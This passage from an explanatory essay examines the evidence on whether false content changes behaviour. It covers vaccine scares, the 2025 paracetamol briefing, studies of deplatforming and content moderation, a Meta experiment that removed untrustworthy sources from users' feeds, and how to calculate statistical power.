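Girls and boys remained almost equally likely to get the first MMR dose, which children receive at 15 months and which the HPV scare should not have affected. The extra fall of 3.3 points among girls is therefore fairly good evidence that the scare reduced MMR vaccination. Parents need not have believed anything false about MMR. Girls' MMR uptake had risen above boys' when the HPV vaccine gave them another reason to see the doctor, and they lost that lead when they stopped going. If the scare also put off some parents of boys, the true effect was larger than 3.3 points.

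In Denmark, HPV vaccination fell most among daughters of the most educated mothers, a pattern similar to the earlier fall in MMR uptake in England. Hansen and Schmidtblaicher cite another study in which HPV vaccination fell less among immigrants, who may have followed Danish news less closely.

Much of the decline was delay rather than permanent refusal. *Resilience of HPV vaccine uptake in Denmark* (Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer, 2020) reports that uptake averaged 50% of its original level in the two years after the documentary, then 109% between May 2017 and February 2019, as older girls caught up. At the worst point, more than 16,000 girls born in 2003 were behind schedule. By 2019, 80% of all girls born in 2003 had started the course, compared with 94% or 95% of the oldest groups. This left a shortfall of fewer than 5,000 girls. Across all ages, about 26,000 girls still lacked a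 first dose they would otherwise have had.

Vaccine compliance started rising in late 2016, before the health authorities began a national campaign for the vaccine in May 2017. The campaign may have sped up the recovery.

### The White House statement on paracetamol

On 22 September 2025, President Trump held a briefing about Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen). He said its use in pregnancy was linked to a "very increased risk of autism" and advised women to take it only if they could not "tough it out", according to Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted* (2026). A White House statement, *FACT* (2025), made the weaker claim that there was "mounting evidence finding a connection". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to doctors the same day, advising them to minimise use in pregnancy. But it also acknowledged that "a causal relationship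 has not been established", Fortune (2025) reported.

Several studies had found an association between taking paracetamol in pregnancy and autism in the child. But women take paracetamol for fever and pain, and fever in pregnancy is also associated with autism, so it may be a confounder. The largest recent study followed nearly 2.5 million people born in Sweden. Scientific American's *Does Tylenol Use during Pregnancy Cause Autism?* reports that autism was 0.09 percentage points more common among those whose mothers had taken the drug, and that this difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings. Saying that studies had found a connection was therefore true but misleading. The best evidence contradicted Trump's warning that taking the drug greatly raises the risk of autism.

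Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett, both doctors, compared hospital orders after the briefing with the level expected from earlier weeks. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) summarises their results. Paracetamol orders for pregnant women in emergency departments were about 10% below the expected level over the study period, which ran to early December. The shortfall was 16% in the first month and 20% in the third week. HealthDay reports an average fall of 22.5 orders per 1,000 visits, which implies a drop from about 225 to about 202.

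The comparisons make a general change in emergency care unlikely. Paracetamol orders for non-pregnant women of the same age did not change significantly, and neither did orders for opioids or a common intravenous fluid, according to epocrates' *White House autism stance tied to acetaminophen, leucovorin prescribing shifts* (2026). The drop in orders for pregnant women faded after several weeks. Some of the rebound may be seasonal, because people use more paracetamol in late autumn and the model did not adjust for this. Faust and Barnett acknowledge that their design does not prove the briefing caused the change, but it is hard to think of another cause that would have affected only pregnant women and only this drug in that week.

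It is less clear what people were responding to. The records do not show whether patients refused the drug or doctors stopped offering it, and a doctor who held back may have been following the FDA's letter without believing Trump. The letter gave little reason to withhold a single dose, though, because the FDA (2025) wrote that any risk might be greatest for women who take the drug continually throughout pregnancy. The study also misses most paracetamol use, since women can buy it without a prescription.

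Officials at the briefing also promoted leucovorin, a form of folate, as a treatment for autism, although the evidence consisted of a few small trials with mixed results. New prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 rose to 71% above the expected level, and 72% of leucovorin prescriptions went to children with an autism diagnosis. The absolute increase was small, at 17.5 extra prescriptions per 100,000 visits. Another study, described in CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*, reported a rise of 1,348% among children aged 10 or under. It measured from February 2025, so its figure includes any growth in the seven months before the briefing.

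### Falsehood, authority or publicity

These claims had unusually powerful support. They came from a leading medical journal, a court, a national broadcaster and a president, and the news media repeated them for weeks or years. Most were also easy to act on, since people only had to miss an appointment or decline a tablet. Leucovorin is an exception because parents had to get a prescription, but many of them had a child with a condition that has few treatments.

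None of the studies compares a false warning with a true one from the same source, so they cannot show how much the falsehood itself mattered. Research on true revelations suggests that information does not have to be false to have similar effects. Hansen and Schmidtblaicher cite studies in which black men in the United States visited doctors less after learning about the Tuskegee experiment, in which officials had left men with syphilis untreated. Vaccination in Pakistan fell after people learned that the CIA had used a vaccination programme in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. Anderberg and colleagues cite research in which educated people also reacted faster to accurate warnings about smoking and AIDS, so English parents seem to have treated a false warning about MMR much as people treat true ones.

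The effects of authority and publicity are also hard to separate, because journalists cover what courts and presidents say. The timing in England suggests that heavy publicity was not always necessary. Most of the extra decline among educated parents came early, when the BBC's news website published only 15 articles about the controversy in two years. Less educated parents reacted mainly after 2000, and coverage surged in 2001. A prominent source may have been enough to influence people who followed medical news, while others may have responded only once coverage was heavy.

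The White House case shows that official authority has limited effect without publicity. The FDA's written announcement, issued the same day as the White House briefing, corrected much of what officials had said there, but Barnett and Faust note that it received comparatively little media attention. In the two weeks after the briefing, searches linking paracetamol with autism and pregnancy were more than 13 times the expected number.

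The Danish documentary combined moving personal stories, accusations against the health authorities and a suggestion that the vaccine was dangerous, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from that suggestion. A programme that told the same stories but explained that the vaccine was probably not to blame might have had much less effect, or almost as much. Falsehood still affects the harm, because parents who refuse a vaccine over an imaginary danger can leave their children exposed to measles or cancer without protecting them from anything. People who invent dangers can also make them as frightening as they like.

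### Which events get studied

Researchers usually learn about a vaccine scare because vaccination fell sharply. Noel Brewer, who co-wrote two of the three Danish studies, told Technology Networks that a large drop in vaccination is "almost always because there's an unproven vaccine safety scare". He cited Japan, where HPV vaccination fell from 70% to 7% in one year. Even if he is right, that would not show that most scares cause large drops.

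Suppose two of 50 scares reduce uptake by 40 points and the other 48 have no effect. The average effect is 1.6 points. If researchers study only the two that coincided with a collapse in uptake, the published average will be 40 points.

Scares with no apparent effect are easy to find. Gørtz and colleagues mention a period of negative coverage of MMR that did not appear to reduce uptake in Denmark. In December 2013, the American talk show *Katie* broadcast emotional stories of alleged injuries from the HPV vaccine, much like those on TV2. Other journalists immediately criticised the programme, and its host apologised within a week. Hansen and Schmidtblaicher suggest that this quick response may have prevented a decline like Denmark's. The programme might also have had little effect even without the criticism and apology.

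This objection applies more to generalising from the cases than to the cases themselves. A fall in compliance from 95% to 30% is just as large however researchers came to study it. The objection is stronger for small changes, because someone who starts with a dip in the data can usually find an alarming news story from around that time. Denmark's smaller decline in 2013, which Hansen and Schmidtblaicher link to a series of newspaper articles, is more open to this objection than the collapse in 2015.

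A fairer sample would select scares by how much media coverage they received, before anyone looked at vaccination records. The paracetamol study comes closer to this, since the briefing would have been an obvious event to study whatever happened afterwards. Its estimate, a 10% fall that faded within months, is far smaller than Denmark's, even though the source was the president of the United States. Event studies can also underestimate the effect of false content, because they miss gradual change. If someone sees false claims about vaccines every week for ten years and slowly loses trust, no single date separates before from after.

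## Deplatforming: what removing accounts can and cannot show

Deplatforming removes accounts, groups or a whole service from an online platform or its hosting. It is roughly the opposite of a health scare, which brings a false claim to a large audience within days. If false content changes what people do, suddenly removing much of it should also change what they do.

Researchers have rarely been able to test this directly, because a platform's records show what people post but not whether they later get vaccinated or attack someone. A removal could lead to a chain of outcomes:

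1. The removed accounts stop posting false content on the platform.
2. Their followers, and others who kept their accounts, share less of it.
3. People see less of it in total, counting every site they use.
4. Fewer people believe the false claims.
5. People behave differently offline.

A removal can succeed at one step and fail at the next, so it matters which outcome a study measured. In *What we talk about when we talk about deplatforming Trump*, Babwah Brennen and Perault (2022) found that existing research mostly concerned the first two steps. That research suggested that bans reduce problematic content on the platform that imposes them.

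### Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Twitter banned Trump two days later and removed about 70,000 other accounts by 12 January. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effects using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Twitter had removed 1,361 of them, or about 0.25%, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*.

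The researchers counted posts and retweets that linked to misinformation. According to Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6*, David Lazer, who led the study, said sharing of these links fell by about 50% after the purge. The count would exclude false claims posted without a link.

In an invented example, Twitter users share 1,000 false links a day before a purge of accounts and 500 a day afterwards. Several effects can combine to produce that drop.

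| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed accounts | 300 | 0 | −300 |
| Their followers | 400 | 250 | −150 |
| Everyone else | 300 | 250 | −50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |

*Invented figures for false links shared per day.*

The first 300 links disappeared because suspended accounts cannot post. The followers' sharing fell by 38%, compared with 17% for everyone else. If their sharing had also fallen by 17% without the purge, they would have shared 333 links, so the purge would account for about 83 of the 150-link drop. That part of the drop could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because people who used to retweet the banned accounts had less to retweet.

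McCabe and colleagues found that followers of the removed accounts circulated less misinformation after the purge. They also found that many other people who had spread misinformation left Twitter without being banned.

### A cutoff in time

Esterling (2022), in *Deplatforming Right-Wing Extremists on Twitter Following the January 6 Insurrection*, described the team's method as a sharp regression discontinuity. In this case the cutoff is a date. Researchers fit one trend to the days before it and another to the days after it, and measure the jump between them:

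false links on day t = a + b × t + J × after + c × t × after

Here t is the number of days since the cutoff, "after" is 1 once the accounts have gone and 0 before, and J is the jump. The key assumption is that without the purge, sharing would have continued smoothly through the cutoff.

The days from 6 to 12 January are a problem because they include the riot, a surge of posts about it and a purge of accounts that was still under way. Leaving them out stops the surge from distorting the trend before or after. But the analysis then has to extend both trends across the missing week, and the jump between them includes the effect of everything that happened that week.

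Placebo dates can show whether sharing often changes by half in an ordinary week. If it does, the fall in January would mean little. But placebo dates cannot separate the effect of the purge from that of the riot, because no other date had only one of them.

Comparing followers of the removed accounts with non-followers is a difference-in-differences design, which is valid only if the riot would have changed both groups' sharing by the same amount without the removals. That is hard to believe because many followers were presumably Trump supporters, who had more reason than other people to be ashamed of the riot, fear arrest or give up on overturning the election.

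### Why the size of the effect is unknown

McCabe and colleagues say they cannot identify the size of the effect because the purge coincided with the events surrounding the attack. Esterling had written in an abstract two years earlier that Twitter's action reduced misinformation "substantially", so the team became more cautious.

Sharing would probably have fallen anyway. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol Reduced*, report that sharing dropped immediately after Trump's victory in 2016 but stayed high from the 2020 election until 6 January. Much of what circulated in those weeks concerned the election result, which some people still hoped to reverse, and there was less to argue about once Congress had certified it and Joe Biden had taken office.

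In the same week, Facebook and YouTube also removed content and accounts, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Each of these actions may have left Twitter users with fewer false stories to link to.

We can at least be confident that the ban reduced sharing of misinformation by the removed accounts, since they had been sharing it and the ban stopped them. The evidence that it also reduced sharing by their followers is weaker, because the riot alone might have made the followers share less.

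### Vaccine posts over the next two years

Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about Twitter's removals in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). They criticised McCabe and colleagues for not following the effects over a long period or comparing separate communities. They collected more than 400 million tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, posted by 6.7 million accounts between February 2020 and December 2022, and used retweets to sort the accounts into 25 communities.

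Twitter started removing false claims about the vaccines in late December 2020. In March 2021 it introduced a "five strikes" policy, under which it warned and eventually banned accounts that kept posting such claims. The share of tweets from vaccine-sceptical communities nevertheless rose from roughly 25% before these policies to 60% by the end of 2022. Retweets of their posts also rose, from about one per 500 followers to one per 200.

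Broniatowski and colleagues used each community's earlier tweets to forecast what it would have posted without the policies. They then compared the gap between forecast and actual posts with the same gap in an opposing community, such as public health agencies. This method is called a comparative interrupted time series and is related to difference-in-differences.

The removals seem to have worked on the accounts they targeted. In the first period, the odds that a tweet came from the most prominent American sceptics were 67% below the forecast. After the January purge, the odds for the community that included Trump's account were 86% below the forecast. But during the five-strikes period, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times the forecast for right-wing commentators. If other accounts took over the banned accounts' audience, a study of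 the banned accounts alone would have overstated the purge's success.

Broniatowski and colleagues deliberately describe these results in "non-causal" language. The results would support a causal reading only if other events, such as the vaccine rollout and the Capitol attack, affected sceptical and pro-vaccine communities equally. They argue that finding no change would have been inconclusive, but that an increase indicates the policy failed to reduce misinformation relative to the comparison groups.

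This accurately describes what happened, but it doesn't establish what would have happened without the removals. Sceptical posts might have increased even more. The researchers reply that it is highly implausible that another event hid a successful policy, because the event would have had to coincide with the policy, affect mainly sceptics, outweigh the policy's benefits and last for two years. But vaccination campaigns and vaccine requirements fit that description quite well. The increase was largest among Canadian sceptics, whose odds were 5.3 times the forecast, and in early 2022 protests against vaccine requirements for lorry drivers paralysed Ottawa.

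The rise from 25% to 60% is also a change in shares, so it could have happened without sceptics posting more. If sceptics keep posting 25 tweets while everyone else goes from 75 to 17, the sceptics' share rises to about 60%. People who had been vaccinated may well have stopped talking about vaccination.

In a second analysis, Broniatowski and colleagues used Twitter's monthly counts of removed posts and suspended accounts, and largely confirmed their results. But Twitter probably removed more in months when people posted more false claims, so removals and false content would rise together even if every removal reduced false content.

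Their measures also only partly track falsehood. Sceptical communities talked more about civil liberties and politics after the removals, but people can argue that a vaccine mandate is unjust without making a false claim. The websites these communities linked to also declined in quality over time, which is better evidence that false content increased.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Sharing of false links across Twitter could have dropped in January 2021 while vaccine sceptics became more prominent over the next two years. Neither study measured whether anyone believed the claims or refused a vaccine.

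### Where the audience went

Twitter's records cannot show whether people found the same content elsewhere. The best evidence comes from the shutdown of Parler, which had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021. Parler returned on 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses two panels of Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their computers or phones. It compares 344 people who had used Parler in December with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram.

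| Change in the chance of visiting on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | Not statistically significant | Not statistically significant |

*Results from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, relative to the comparison group. Someone who visits two sites in a day counts once in the last row.*

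Parler's shutdown seems to have moved its users to other sites without reducing their overall use of fringe sites. This study is stronger than most because it includes people who read but never post. However, Twitter banned Trump three days before the shutdown. If Parler users were more devoted to him than the comparison group was, some might have looked for him on Gab or Telegram even if Parler had stayed online. The data also record visits but not what people saw, so total exposure to false content might have risen or fallen.

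Banning people from a large platform may work differently, since casual followers may not bother to look for them elsewhere. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and Cluet-i-Martinell, 2025) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers. After a year, the bans had reduced Google searches for them by 64% and visits to their Wikipedia pages by 43%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures*. A single event like the Capitol attack cannot explain an average across so many bans. But platforms often ban people at the height of a controversy, when interest in them would soon have faded anyway, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers predicted that decline. Google searches may also miss loyal fans, who can watch the person's videos on Rumble without searching for them.

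This difference between casual and devoted audiences limits what a ban can show about behaviour. The compliers, the people whose exposure the ban reduces, are probably the least committed viewers. If false content mainly affects people who follow it from site to site, removing it from one platform would change little, however harmful it was.

### Polarisation after the purge

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, studied ordinary users instead of the banned accounts. They had surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 election, and estimated how liberal or conservative each person was from the news sites they linked to. They matched 762 of these people with Reddit users who had shared similar news in 2020. Reddit users lived through the same events, but their platform had no purge on that scale.

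After Twitter's purge, liberals and conservatives on Twitter moved further apart, by about the distance between *The Washington Post* and the more liberal HuffPost. Within a few weeks they were no more extreme than before the purge, and they kept becoming more moderate. The matched Reddit users became less extreme immediately but showed no similar trend over the longer term.

A study that ended in January would have concluded that the purge polarised people, while one that began in March might have concluded the opposite. Buntain and Snegovaya caution against interpreting their results as explicitly causal. The main analysis included only people still active on Twitter in the final round of data collection, and conservatives were more likely to have left, so it reveals little about how the purge affected those it drove away.

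The researchers found little sign of migration, with 16 people linking to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the purge and 23 afterwards. This is weak evidence, because people can move to Gab without linking to it on Twitter. The study also measured the political lean of news sites rather than the accuracy of their stories.

### A ban with a comparison across borders

The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, so researchers again had to separate the effects of a removal from those of a major event. This time they had a better comparison, because people outside the EU saw news of the same war but were not subject to the ban.

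Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, compared Twitter users connected to the two outlets with unconnected users, inside and outside the EU. Their triple-difference design works as follows:

effect = (change among connected EU users − change among unconnected EU users) − (the same difference outside the EU)

The first subtraction removes changes that affected all EU users. The second removes any tendency of RT's audience to react differently to the war, provided that this tendency was the same inside and outside the EU. Pro-Russian output fell by 21.7% among connected EU users. In a simpler comparison with users outside the EU, it fell by 13.6% among all EU users. Other pro-Russian accounts did not make up for the decline.

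This is more convincing evidence than the January purge that a removal can affect what other people post, but it covers only their posts on Twitter. ISD's *Banning RT and Sputnik across Europe* describes how RT's German service opened accounts on VK and Odysee, while supporters exchanged tips for getting round the ban. Pro-Russian posts also include opinions and accurate reports, so a 21.7% fall in those posts does not mean that false claims fell by 21.7%.

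### Germany's moderation law and attacks on refugees

Few studies measure offline behaviour. The most relevant one concerns Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which became law in October 2017. It allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to promptly remove illegal hateful posts that users reported.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first examined tweets containing the German word for "refugee". They scored each tweet's toxicity with Google software that estimates how many people would find the tweet rude or disrespectful. After the law, toxicity scores fell by 19% among users whose earlier tweets were the most toxic, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), relative to other users.

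The 5% figure is probably the better guide. If researchers select people because their past tweets were unusually toxic, their average toxicity tends to fall later even if no law changes, since some of them were only temporarily more toxic than usual. Selecting people because they follow the AfD largely avoids this problem.

To measure offline effects, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared municipalities with many and few AfD followers on Facebook, using a record of 10,080 attacks and other incidents aimed at refugees. They estimated that the law reduced incidents by 1% for each additional standard deviation in AfD followers per person. Both groups of municipalities had followed similar trends before the law. Incidents did not fall in the same way where the AfD had many voters, so a general calming of right-wing areas probably does not explain the reduction.

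The 1% figure probably understates the relative change. The researchers transformed the incident counts with a function that approximates a logarithm for large counts but not near zero, and most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter. The estimated fall on the transformed scale was 0.009, which is 7 or 8% of the average of 0.12.

They also compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of 21 other countries chosen to match Germany's earlier hate crime figures. Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than this comparison predicted. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law. Germany stood out most, which gives a p-value of 1 in 22, or 0.045. This is the lowest value possible with 22 countries, so the test could not have provided stronger evidence. Homicides,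 which the law should not have affected, showed no clear change.

The law does not seem to have worked by changing people's minds. In a large household survey, attitudes towards refugees did not improve among social media users relative to non-users, even among AfD supporters. Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that the law made it harder to organise attacks, because its estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for those with one. But incidents with several attackers were more common in their data, so the percentage reduction may have been similar. The researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases.

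### How far hate speech can stand in for false content

The German study is good evidence that moderating online posts can affect offline behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about false content, because the software measured how offensive posts were, not whether they were true. "Refugees are trash", one of the researchers' examples, scores 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity but makes no factual claim. A made-up report of a crime by refugees could score close to zero if it were politely worded.

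After the law, toxic users wrote less about rape and terrorism, and some of the missing posts may have contained false rumours. If the law reduced violence by removing such rumours, the result would apply directly to false content. If it reduced violence by making attacks harder to organise, the result would be little evidence about falsehoods, since people can plan an attack without telling each other anything false.

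*Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. Softening a false post would leave its claim false, so false content is a different problem from hate speech.

The response to a ban may also depend on the type of content. The Daily Dot reports that influencers banned for spreading disinformation lost more attention than those banned for hate speech. Results for hate speech also vary between settings. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, in which hiding offensive content did not change how people behaved on the site.

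### From less circulation to less harm

The table shows which outcomes each study measured.

| Study | Posts by removed accounts | Posts by others | Exposure | Beliefs or attitudes | Offline behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Broniatowski and colleagues | Yes, by community | Yes | No | No | No |
| Buntain and Snegovaya | No | Yes | No | No | No |
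| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, on Parler | No | No | Visits to sites | No | No |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, on influencers | No | No | Searches and page views | No | No |
| Caesmann and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | No | Yes | Visits to platforms | Attitudes to refugees | Hate crimes |

It is tempting to reason that if removing accounts reduced the circulation of false content, then the content must have been doing harm. That conclusion needs several further premises:

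- People saw less false content in total, instead of finding it on another site.
- What they saw in its place was less harmful.
- Seeing the false content had been changing their behaviour.
- Taking it away reverses or prevents that change, even for people who have already seen it for years.

A fall in circulation cannot establish the third premise, which is the point in dispute. Suppose a ban stops 500 people from seeing a false claim about a vaccine on Twitter, but 300 of them see it elsewhere. Among the other 200, the ban prevents 12 refusals if seeing the claim raises refusal by 6 percentage points, and none if seeing it has no effect. Twitter's data would look the same in both cases.

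A ban that does not reduce circulation also does not show that the content is harmless, because the platform may not have removed enough of it.

Researchers could instead treat a ban as an instrument, linking the followers of banned accounts to vaccination or court records and comparing them with similar people who followed other accounts. But the exclusion restriction would probably fail, because bans also remove true posts, insults and ways to organise, and they can anger the accounts' followers. If that anger made followers less likely to accept a vaccine, the study would make the false content look harmless or even beneficial.

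## Randomised experiments and what a null result shows

Platforms usually ban accounts in response to a larger event, so the effect of the ban is hard to separate from the effect of the event. In a randomised experiment, people are randomly assigned to keep seeing the content or to stop seeing it. Both groups also live through the same elections and riots, so any difference between them caused by the news or by their earlier traits should be due to chance.

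### What random assignment settles

If a coin toss decides who sees false content, people who distrust doctors are split about equally between the two groups. So are people with any other trait, including traits nobody measured. This removes selection bias, leaving only chance differences between the groups, which shrink as the groups get larger.

Researchers keep this advantage only if they compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to. Comparing them by what they clicked on would reintroduce selection, as Anspach and Carlson recognised.

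An experiment also measures only the effect of the specific change it tests. Halving someone's exposure for three months reveals little about the effect of ten years of exposure. Participants usually have to volunteer, and volunteers may react differently from people who would never join a study.

Effects that spread from one person to another are even harder to capture. Suppose Carla reads that a vaccine is dangerous and talks her brother out of getting it. This is a spillover, an effect on someone who was not directly exposed. If only Carla is in the study, her brother's refusal is not in the data. If he is in the group that did not see the claim, his refusal makes the two groups look more alike. In both cases, the experiment understates the harm. The harm it misses can be large. In Bursztyn and colleagues' model of the early pandemic, about 95% of the additional deaths were among people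 other than the viewers whose precautions had changed.

### Removing repeat offenders from Facebook and Instagram

The largest test of removing false content was a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much content American adults saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. It counted a source as untrustworthy if the source had at least two strikes from Meta, based on outside fact-checkers' ratings.

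| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Adult US accounts | 231 million | 200 million |
| Untrustworthy sources' share of what the median user saw | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Accounts that received about 80% of this content | 53 million (23%) | 22 million (11%) |
| Untrustworthy sources' share among the most exposed 2.5% | 14% or more | 10% or more |

*Results from Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues.*

Most of this content came from sources that people had chosen to follow, with less coming from recommendations and reshared posts, according to AdNews' *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026). Similarly, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it. But a low share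 can still add up. If 1.1% of posts come from untrustworthy sources, someone who sees 250 Facebook posts a day sees nearly three from those sources.

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the presidential election. Meta removed most posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 consenting users, which cut their exposure to such posts in the feed by about 70%. The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance for each platform, covering belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of them, even among people who had seen a lot of this content beforehand.

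These outcomes are all beliefs or attitudes, not acts such as voting or getting vaccinated, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about behaviour. The null result counts against the content having a large effect on behaviour by changing these beliefs, but the surveys could have missed an effect that worked in some other way, for example by telling people where a protest would start.

Surprisingly, false beliefs did not change even though people saw hundreds fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. In Guess and colleagues' 2018 experiment, a single false article was enough to raise belief in its claim. People in the later study may have heard the same claims elsewhere, since the president was repeating many of them on television in late 2020.

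Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. She argues that people who encounter such content already have firm views and may seek it out to reinforce them. This fits the exposure data, but the experiment did not test it. Even if she is right, the content could still be harmful, because years of reading it may have made those views firm.

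### How much the criticisms matter

In an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website, the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu called the study good science but gave several reasons for caution. One is that it counted sources as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught them. Meta's partners published about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched fact-checkers' verdicts to other posts, and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year. Anything this process missed counted as trustworthy.

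This is a serious problem for the exposure figures. The 1.1% covers only known repeat offenders. Other sources also post false or misleading claims, and for vaccines these seem to have mattered far more than flagged content. The figure also includes every accurate or harmless post by a source with two strikes, which inflates it. The problem is milder for the experiment. Undetected falsehoods stayed in both groups' feeds, so they did not bias the comparison, but the result applies only to sources that Meta had already identified.

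Another objection is that the control group was not using ordinary Facebook. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to push down unreliable election news for all users. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24%. They were criticising a companion experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023), which compared Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed. Untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed, which readers could take to mean that the algorithm normally protects people.

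The objection leaves little support for that conclusion. If the emergency changes had applied throughout the experiment, removing their effect would shrink the gap from 41% to roughly 22%. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the time-ordered feed with the ranking Facebook used during the study, and agreed that readers should not extend the result to other periods. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, recalled that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

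The objection matters less for Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' experiment. The emergency changes covered about 51 of its 91 days. If they cut exposure by 24% on those days, they reduced the contrast between the two groups by about 13% over the whole period. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden a larger drop, and the last weeks before a survey may matter most. But even if the contrast were a quarter smaller, a large effect would still be visible.

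How much the treatment reduced exposure matters more. AdNews reports that people in the treatment group saw an average of 2.6 posts a day from these sources on Facebook, compared with 5.6 without the treatment, and 10.6 on Instagram, compared with 22.9. Both are cuts of about 54%. The 70% figure is for the feed, and people may also have seen posts by visiting pages or groups directly. Rizoiu describes the Facebook cut as three posts out of about 250 a day, but over 91 days that adds up to about 270 posts per person, and the Instagram cut adds up to about 1,100.

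A more important weakness is that people in the treatment group still saw about 240 posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook during the experiment, and had seen such posts for years before it. If someone makes up their mind after the first few posts about a rigged election, another 270 will make little difference. The experiment would then find no effect even if those first few posts had done a lot of harm.

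Rizoiu also points out that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. Meta had an interest in a null result, and it paid for recruitment and data collection. But the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication. Registering the outcomes in advance also made it harder to drop inconvenient ones. The project's observer still called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta supplied the data and the strike system, so outsiders had to trust both.

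This is a good reason to want a replication outside Meta's control, but it doesn't explain the null result well. The same collaboration published a less flattering finding about false beliefs on Facebook, described below, and researchers studying WhatsApp in Brazil found a similar null result with their own surveys.

Researchers can no longer repeat the original experiment in the United States, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in 2025, and with it the strikes that identified untrustworthy sources. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*). Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure could now increase considerably. Their estimate of 1.1% is for 2020, when platforms were policing false content unusually hard.

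### The smallest effect a study can find

A null result is informative only about effects that the study could have detected. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For a yes-or-no behaviour and two groups of equal size:

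minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people who do the thing and n is the number of people per group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%. With 8,000 people per group and a behaviour at 50%:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An effect of half a percentage point could decide a close election, but detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group.

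| People per group | Minimum detectable effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 157,000 | 0.5 points | |
| 8,000 | 2.2 points | 16,000 people on one platform |
| 4,000 | 3.1 points | 16,000 people split evenly between two platforms |
| 1,840 | 4.6 points | The most exposed 23% of 16,000 people |
| 350 | 10.6 points | A study of 700 people |
| 200 | 14.0 points | The most exposed 2.5% of 16,000 people |

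*Calculated for a behaviour at 50%, without adjusting for earlier traits.*

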